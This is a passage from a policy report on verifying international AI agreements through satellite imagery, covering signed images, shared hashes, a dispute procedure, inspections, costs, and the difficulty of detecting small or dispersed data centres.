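The satellite's builder could generate the key inside tamper-resistant hardware that never releases it, but the other side would still have to trust the hardware. To address this, the builder could make several identical devices and let the other side choose one to fly and another to take apart. Alternatively, each side could supply its own signing device, and both devices would sign the same sensor readings. An image with two valid signatures would be hard for either side to dismiss. Either device could also be used to spy on or sabotage the satellite, so both sides would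 need to examine the devices before launch.

An international body could hold the keys and archives instead. Baker and colleagues note that the monitored party may find a third party easier to trust. But a new body takes time to set up, and it would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. They mention a possible compromise in which a national verification office employs citizens of other countries for some tasks.

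The archives are an easier problem, because the parties don't all have to hold the images. On the day a provider receives an image, it can send every party the file's hash. The hashes for all 7,800 images would take up about 250 kilobytes a year. If a dispute arose two years later, the provider would release the original and each party would check it against the hash, which would reveal any change made since the hash was sent.

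Governments could also use hashes for images from their own spy satellites. A government could share the hash of a secret image immediately and decide later whether to release the image itself. If it did, a matching hash would rule out a forgery made after the dispute began, when the government knew what it needed the image to show. The image could still have been faked before the hash was shared.

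If a key leaked, the parties would have to stop accepting new signatures made with it. They could still accept images whose hashes they had received before the leak, since a forger couldn't add a file to records that several governments already held.

### When a provider delays or withholds images

In 2026, Planet withheld its images of the Middle East at the American government's request. An agreement that depended on those images would have stopped working there, possibly just when governments most wanted to know what was happening.

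The best protection is contracts with providers in different countries, each able to cover every site alone for a while. The contracts could set delivery deadlines and penalties, but a company will usually obey its own government first. The governments would therefore have to promise not to restrict images of monitored sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing the commitment in the START nuclear treaties not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. An AI agreement could extend that commitment to commercial images.

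A government may still have a legitimate reason to delay an image, such as protecting troops near a data centre. The provider could then send the hash at once and the image later. A two-week delay would slow the monitoring, but an image altered in that time would no longer match the hash. The provider could also release only a crop showing the data centre. A hash of the whole image wouldn't match the crop, so the provider would need to divide the image into tiles and send a hash of each.

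If no images arrive for a week, the monitoring body should record that it has no evidence for that week. If it reported "no violation found" instead, a government could improve its record by withholding images. After a fixed number of weeks without images, the other side should be entitled to an extra flight or an inspection.

### A dispute procedure

Wasil et al. and Koopmanschap and Barten both leave the question of how to resolve disputes to future research. A procedure for disputes over images of data centres could begin with the cheapest and least intrusive checks. The deadlines in this example are illustrative.

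| Deadline | Step | Dispute it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The complaining party states the place, date, equipment and number in writing, and shares its image | A complaint too vague to test |
| Day 2 | The provider releases the original, and all parties check its signature and hash | Someone altered the copy or changed its date |
| Day 7 | The other providers release their nearest images and take new ones | One provider's archive is wrong |
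| Day 10 | The operator explains the difference and supplies electricity and delivery records | Equipment is late, indoors or under repair |
| Day 14 | Inspectors visit the site | The images or records still conflict |
| Day 21 | A joint panel publishes its finding, including any disagreement | The parties dispute what the evidence shows |

The process has to be quick because the evidence can disappear. An operator can remove mobile turbines in days or install missing cooling units in a few weeks. An inspector who visits two months later might find nothing wrong and still be unable to tell what the site looked like on the date of the image.

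Inspections at short notice have precedents. Wasil and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members can request a "challenge inspection" if they suspect a violation. At a data centre, the inspectors' task could be narrow. To settle an argument over ten cooling units, they could walk around the yard, count the units and read the capacity on each label. They would have to enter the building only if the operator said some units were indoors, and even then they wouldn't need access to the servers.

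An operator might refuse access to the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a procedural violation, and that others could presume it indicates a more serious violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, an operator with something to hide would do better to refuse.

The panel should decide only what was at the site and how certain the evidence is. Governments would then decide how to respond. Keeping the decisions separate would make it harder for a government to reject a turbine count because it disliked the likely penalty.

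*Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim nuclear agreement, building on the Cold War's SALT II treaty, that the parties would verify with satellites and other remote sensing instead of inspections. That may work for missile launchers, which analysts can count from above, and it could also work for a limit on the number of data halls or turbines. It can't work for a limit on chips or training runs, because those aren't visible from above.

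### Objections

Companies and governments may object that monitoring would expose their secrets. The objection is weak for outdoor equipment, because anyone can often buy an image of it for a few hundred dollars. Inspections and electricity records are more sensitive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, replies that governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures than these. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

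His reply is less convincing for data centres that run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of these sites but point out that many contain no AI chips. An agreement might exempt declared military sites from routine visits, but those sites would be an obvious place to hide chips. Governments would then need another way to account for the chips, such as tracking them from the factory.

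Cost is a smaller problem for governments. Buying 7,800 images a year, each covering 10 square kilometres, would cost $1.2 million to $23 million at $15 to $300 per square kilometre, which is within the Federation of American Scientists' price range. Analysts, signing hardware and inspections would add to that, but companies and governments are spending tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on large data centres. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost, at most, about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, if the rules covered only AI development that needs very large amounts of computing.

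A county or a residents' group would need something cheaper, and could drop the parts meant to stop a hostile government.

| Requirement | Permit for turbines at one site | Agreement between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One clear image a month, on varying dates | Several attempts a week |
| Resolution | 50 cm | 30 cm, or finer for chiller fans |
| Sources | One supplier, with a second in a dispute | Three providers in different countries |
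| Signing | By the supplier on delivery | Beside the sensor |
| Originals | Supplier keeps them until the permit expires | Provider keeps them, all parties hold the hashes |
| Detector tests | Only if someone wants to rely on a detector | Joint collection, partly secret |
| Final check | Visit by a county inspector | Short-notice visit by a joint team |

Twelve images a year, each covering 10 square kilometres, would cost $36,000 at $300 per square kilometre. The county could make the operator pay as a condition of the permit, as long as the supplier delivered the images directly to the county.

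The most serious objection is that images can't reveal small or dispersed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with cooling units like those on many ordinary buildings.

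Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of a classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may detect more than the classifier did. But a government that deliberately hid its sites could make them harder to find than those in the test, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s.

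A government could also divide a large project among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They think a state determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more. Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

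According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. At their figure of about a kilowatt per chip, such a group would draw about 16 kilowatts, and no satellite image could distinguish its site from an ordinary office. Monitoring at that scale has to rely on chip tracking, inspections and informants.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. After that, they could use images mainly to check that declared sites matched their declarations.

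Nuclear monitoring had a similar gap. Baker reports that an early IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it after discovering how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. He notes that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand later. Exchanging hashes and images of a few large, publicly announced data centres would be a modest start and wouldn't require access to server rooms.
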